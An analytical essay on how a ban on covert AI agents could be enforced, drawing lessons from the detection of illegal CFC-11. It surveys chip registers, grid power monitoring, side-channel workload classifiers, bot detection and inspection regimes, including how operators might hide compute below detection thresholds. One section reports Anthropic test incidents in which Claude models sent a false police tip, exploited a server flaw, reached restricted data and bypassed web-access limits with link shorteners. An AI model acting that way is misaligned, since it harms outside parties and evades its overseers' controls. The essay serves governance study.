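*How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout*, which is about climate policy, disputes the claim that the ozone problem was easy. It argues that the treaty pushed industry towards goals that were out of reach at first. As deadlines approached, governments allowed small, time-limited exemptions for essential uses that had no alternative, and an impartial technical body reviewed them. The patent evidence partly supports this account, since firms did most of their work on substitutes after 1986.

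A deadline for agents might likewise encourage companies to develop better services. They could design software that showed an employee only the decisions that mattered and handled routine hand-offs between services automatically. In the earlier example, cutting the employee's time from an hour to six minutes would reduce the cost of using services from $31 to $4. An agent would still cost only $1, but many firms might pay the extra $3 to stay within the law. They would be less willing if their competitors were using agents without being caught.

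## What could reveal covert AI agents as air samples revealed CFC-11?

Enforcers of a ban on AI agents would need a way to find covert ones, and the air measurements that exposed illegal CFC-11 are an obvious model. They worked for four reasons:

1. Nobody could make foam with CFC-11 without releasing some of it.
2. The gas lasted for decades and spread around the world, so a dozen sites were enough to measure the global average.
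3. Scientists knew roughly what to expect. Legal production had ended, so emissions should have been falling.
4. Outsiders could measure it without permission. Air from Shandong reached a South Korean island whether or not Chinese officials wanted it to.

AI agents leave traces too, but none of them has all four properties:

| Trace | Unavoidable? | Lasting and widespread? | Steady baseline? | Open to outsiders? |
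|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air | Yes | Yes | Yes, and falling | Yes |
| Chip sales and location records | Mostly, for new AI chips | Only where someone keeps the records | No, sales are growing fast | Partly, through customs data and company accounts |
| Electricity and heat | Yes | No | Often, for a single building | For very large sites; otherwise only with the electricity company's help |
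| Cloud providers' customer records | No, some users own their machines | Only while the provider keeps them | No | No |
| Agent traffic on websites | Only for agents that use the web | No, each site sees its own visitors | No | Each site's owner can check |
| Identifiers that agents carry | No, a covert user can leave them out | No | Not needed | Yes, where agents carry them |
| Whistleblowers | No, but likelier in large projects | While people remember | Not needed | Yes, if someone comes forward |

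Electricity use is the closest equivalent to CFC-11 in air samples, because every computer needs electricity. But a banned AI agent uses the same kind of power as a legal translation service, so a meter reading is more like a measurement of HFC-23, which lawful factories can emit, than one of CFC-11.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Chip records are a good place to start because few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory those processors need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory to the data centre.

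Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after more work. That is enough for 100 hidden data centres with 10,000 chips each, or 62,500 clusters of 16.

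Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings housing only 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites. It also uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures locate chips by country, much as the samples from Mauna Loa located the source of the CFC-11 by continent.

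Satellite images can reveal the largest data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a computer program that examined such images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study, and they think an operator who tried to hide might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

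Smaller sites might show up in electricity data. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that 16 H100s would add about 26 kilowatts (kW) to a building's consumption. Each chip needs about 1 kW including its share of the server, and cooling adds roughly 60%. About 20 American homes together use 26 kW.

Such a cluster would look odd on its own meter because it runs day and night. Parshall measures this with the load factor, a building's average power divided by its peak. An office that averages 50 kW and peaks at 100 kW has a load factor of 0.5, while a room of busy AI chips would be close to 1. Among 796 real buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a computer model of American commercial buildings, seven or eight out of 492,000 exceeded 0.9. At these two rates, inspectors would have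 between 8 and 3,700 innocent buildings to check among the 492,000. The real number is probably nearer the upper figure, since a model is likely to leave out unusual buildings, but inspectors could check either number.

Electricity companies have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro, the provincial electricity company, compared the power it sent down each line with the power that customers' meters recorded, searched where the two didn't match, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Much as in a top-down estimate of emissions, the company measured a total and subtracted everything it could explain. However, this worked because the growers were bypassing their meters. An AI operator who paid the bill would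 leave no unexplained difference, so investigators would have to rely on the pattern of use.

The electrical signal will also get weaker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that needs 26 kW today would need about 10 kW in two years and 4 kW in four, if the power used for cooling fell in proportion. Four kilowatts is a little more than three average American homes use.

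Other researchers have tried to work out what chips are doing from the power they draw, mainly to distinguish training (building a model) from inference (running a finished one). Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of the power used by a single Nvidia chip as it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a detector that had learned only from the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises and did worse on the fourth.

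These are good results, but they come from one chip in a laboratory. If an inspector checked 100,000 chips at the same accuracy, about 3,000 results would be wrong. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, try to recognise training from the power use of a whole data centre. This would be more practical, but they had to test their method on simulated data.

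The larger difficulty for a ban on agents is that running an agent and running a legal service are both inference, so even a perfect version of these detectors would put them in the same category. Such a detector could help stop someone from training a new agent in secret, but it wouldn't reveal that a company had connected an existing model to its email and bank accounts.

### Finding a few agents on ordinary machines

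Running an agent takes much less equipment than training one. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how investigators could spot stray AI systems from public information, said that the most capable models need at least 8 to 16 chips to run in a standard set-up and 72 or more in some others. A set-up of 8 to 16 chips is no larger than the smallest cluster that Parshall considers.

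Parshall's inspection estimates show how much this matters. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip cluster among their other equipment. If inspectors visit sites at random and always recognise a cluster when they see one, the chance that they miss every cluster is:

chance of missing all = (1 − share of sites visited)^(number of clusters)

Parshall gives results for two sizes of covert training run. The last row applies the same formula to a single cluster.

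| Hidden clusters of 16 chips | Share of sites to visit for a 95% chance of finding one | Visits a year, over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 131 (a large training run) | about 2% | 2,649 |
| 13 (a run a tenth of the size) | about 21% | 24,112 |
| 1 (enough to run some agents) | 95% | about 112,000 |

The American workplace safety agency makes around 30,000 inspections a year. Inspectors with the same capacity could catch either training run, because each run needs many sites and they only have to find one, but they would probably miss the single cluster.

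Most people who wanted to use an agent secretly wouldn't need a hidden cluster, since they could rent machines in a lawful data centre. Satellites and power meters would then show nothing unusual. Only the cloud provider would have direct evidence, because it knows who is paying and how heavily they use the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is again about detecting training, and studies what a provider could learn from readings that the chips already produce. Its test set includes 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs that did not involve AI.

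Checks on customers' identities have had less attention. Only two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require cloud providers to check who their customers are, and the comparison gives no error rates. Knowing a customer's name would help investigators once they had a suspect. But a firm running a banned agent and a firm running a chatbot for its customers could have identical accounts and similar bills.

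Websites can collect evidence of the agents that visit them. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) built a test website and recorded seven AI browsing agents and human volunteers as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents used real browsers, so the browsers' technical details often did not distinguish them. Their typing, scrolling and mouse movements were more distinctive, and Wang's classifier detected all seven. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted bots, detected only one.

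Seven out of seven is encouraging, but for enforcement the rate of false alarms matters at least as much. Suppose a website has a million visits a day and covert agents make 1,000 of them (all the figures here are invented). A detector that catches 99% of agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human visits would flag 990 agent visits and 9,990 human ones. More than nine in ten flagged visits would be human. A shop could show every flagged visitor a puzzle, but an inspector could hardly investigate 11,000 visits a day. Experience outside the laboratory has also been discouraging. One security engineer in *Signals in the Noise* said of years of attempts to flag odd server or browser behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that."

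Covert AI agents could be easier to detect if legal AI systems had to identify themselves. Many automated visitors already send a name with each request, but *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that a program can send a false one. It therefore looks for patterns in network traffic and browser behaviour that reveal which agent is visiting. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) takes a similar approach with websites built to attract agents.

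An identifier would work rather like an import licence for CFCs. If a trusted body issued identifiers that were hard to forge, websites could recognise lawful services and concentrate on the remaining automated traffic. A covert agent without an identifier would still have to pass as a person, so websites looking for it would again risk false alarms, mistaking real people for agents. Websites cannot detect an agent that works only on a company's own files.

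Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblower programmes could work even if developers spread a project over many small clusters. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources in general as highly feasible and available within a year. Neither gives a detection rate, which would be hard to measure because nobody can count the cases that went unreported.

The chance that someone reports a violation probably depends most on how many people know about it. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 10% with five people and 64% with 50. Parshall expects each 16-chip cluster to need about one visit from a technician a year, so a training run spread over 130 clusters would employ at least one or two people full time, and electricians and building staff might notice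 something too. A person working alone can use an agent without telling anyone, but a company that used agents throughout its sales department would find the secret much harder to keep. Whistleblowers are therefore the most promising of these sources for detecting commercial use on rented machines.

Detecting CFC-11 through air measurements resembles searching for a large data centre. The measurements revealed thousands of extra tonnes a year, but emissions from many small plants could have fallen within NOAA's uncertainty of 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes a year. An agent on a rented machine is more like a single foam workshop in Shandong, and identifying such workshops took interviews, laboratory tests and court records.

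### A baseline that keeps growing

Illegal CFC-11 production was revealed when emissions rose by about 25% at a time when they should have been falling. A similar rise in the computing power of AI chips sold would not stand out, because legal sales normally grow that much in three months. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (October 2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% every three months.

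Growth also makes a covert operation of constant size harder to see. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips suit that work better. Suppose a hidden operation uses 1% of the world's capacity today, stays the same size and never buys newer chips. If growth continued at these rates, its share would shrink as follows:

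| Measured against | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI computing capacity | 1% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Capacity to run agents | 1% | 0.22% | 0.05% |

A successful phase-out of CFC-11 made cheating easier to detect over time, at least in principle, because other emissions fell. An extra 13 Gg on top of 54 Gg of other emissions is 19% of the total. If the other emissions halved as old foam disappeared, the same 13 Gg would be 33%. A ban on agents would not have this advantage, because it would leave a fast-growing legal AI industry in place.

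Scientists could measure CFC-11 itself, but enforcers of the ban would mostly be measuring computing power, which legal services also use. So even though the legal number of general agents would be zero, much as legal production of CFC-11 was close to zero, enforcers would still need to know how much computing the legal services should require. That amount changes whenever a new model comes out or customers find a new use for an old one.

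A register of chips partly avoids this problem because it accounts for each chip separately. If a company bought 10,000 chips and could show inspectors only 9,000, the missing 1,000 would be suspicious no matter how fast the industry was growing. This is a reason to prefer chip records to a search for unexplained rises in electricity use. But a register wouldn't show what the other 9,000 chips were being used for.

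### How long one developer took to notice

Even a company with full records of its models' actions can be slow to notice a problem. On 18 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder.

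The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months, although the two dates are 81 days apart. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police, and nobody at the department knew that an AI system had written it.

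Two days later, Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four groups. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal.

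Most of the cases came from a review of transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model does) that Anthropic had begun in July. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often such behaviour occurred. A detection rate therefore cannot be calculated. Rijo also reports that the operator of the link-shortening service da.gd contacted Anthropic, so at least one outsider did not wait for the company to get in touch.

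An earlier case took longer to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A faulty set-up had left the tests connected to the internet. The company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, which happened in January, went unnoticed until August, when staff came across it while collecting material for an outside evaluator.

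Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan first picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further cases as serious as the first four and published the results on 9 September. Once it knew what to look for and where, it could search the records within weeks. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody was looking in the right place. The detection of illegal CFC-11 was similarly delayed while scientists spent years suspecting that the weather explained their measurements.

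These were accidents in Anthropic's own tests, and the company had no reason to make them hard to detect. An enforcer looking for covert agents would face people who were trying to hide, and would usually have no transcripts. Seven months is therefore more likely to be too short than too long an estimate of the time needed to find a single agent's misbehaviour, unless the victim notices first.

### Would a monitoring network help?

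Since no single signal is enough, most proposals combine several. Three authors connected with Uppsala University's arms control centre proposed one such system after a two-day research event in April 2026, drawing on the centre's data on 99 inspection and monitoring arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, want a new international organisation with these powers:

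- A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud providers, along with readings that companies chose to share.
- Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or a government's request, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities.
- Some anomalies in computing use would trigger an inspection automatically, without a government having to accuse anyone.

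The treaty data give this design some support. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time, compared with 5% for treaties between two countries. Such organisations also relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These figures show what governments have been willing to accept, but not how well the design would work for AI.

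Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to demand inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. Triggering inspections automatically addresses this problem. The air measurements avoided it in the CFC-11 case, because scientists raised the alarm and no government had to accuse China first. But an automatic trigger needs a threshold. If legal computing is growing quickly, a low threshold would cause frequent inspections of new data centres, and a high one would miss anything small.

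Koopmanschap and Barten instead divide the problem into three jobs: keeping track of new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that monitored data centres obey the rules. They think that as violations get smaller, tracking new chips and policing monitored data centres remain possible, but finding hidden chips does not. The strictest version of their scheme would move every AI chip into a monitored building, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the work that operators declared, and shut the building down if they couldn't resolve their doubts.

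For a ban on agents, this sort of monitoring looks more useful than a search for secret buildings, because most covert agents would probably run on chips whose location is already known. It would still miss agents on ordinary computers, since Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis. Putting cameras in data centres also requires permission, whereas NOAA could sample the air over Hawaii without China's consent, which was one of the best features of the CFC method.

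Permission to monitor is hard to get because monitoring exposes secrets. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell a test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

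Daley expects AI to bring a harder version of this dispute. A monitor who checked whether a data centre was obeying a limit could also learn how its owner organises research, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do military work. Better analysis would help the monitor catch cheats, but also let it extract more secrets from the same data. The inspected country would then share less, so others would have more doubts about its compliance and demand more access. An air sample from Jeju raises this problem much less, because it reveals little about a factory apart from its emissions.

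Daley writes about an agreement on training. Enforcing a ban on agents could be even more intrusive, because a monitor might need to see what a customer asked for and what the system did next to tell an agent from a service. That information could include private emails, medical questions or business plans. Daley suggests designing monitoring so that it reveals little beyond whether a site complies, and letting the inspected party check what the monitor collected and kept. But he says it is conjecture whether this could work against a determined state. He also argues that governments, rather than engineers, must decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable.

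Cost is a less serious objection, at least for the network itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors, about as many as the chemical weapons organisation has, would cost $8 million to $13 million a year at inspectors' salaries and $50 million to $300 million at the engineers' salaries. By comparison, countries have paid about $150 million a year into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Governments could afford the inspectors if they took the danger seriously, though they might struggle to keep staff whom AI companies also wanted to hire.

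Searching for small sites would be the expensive part. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year worldwide. Under Parshall's random inspections, catching a modest training run could take 24,000 inspections a year in the United States alone, and catching one small cluster of agents could take several times as many. Inspectors would also have to keep learning new methods. The chemical weapons treaty still relies largely on procedures from 1997, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so an inspection manual could be out of date before every government had approved it.
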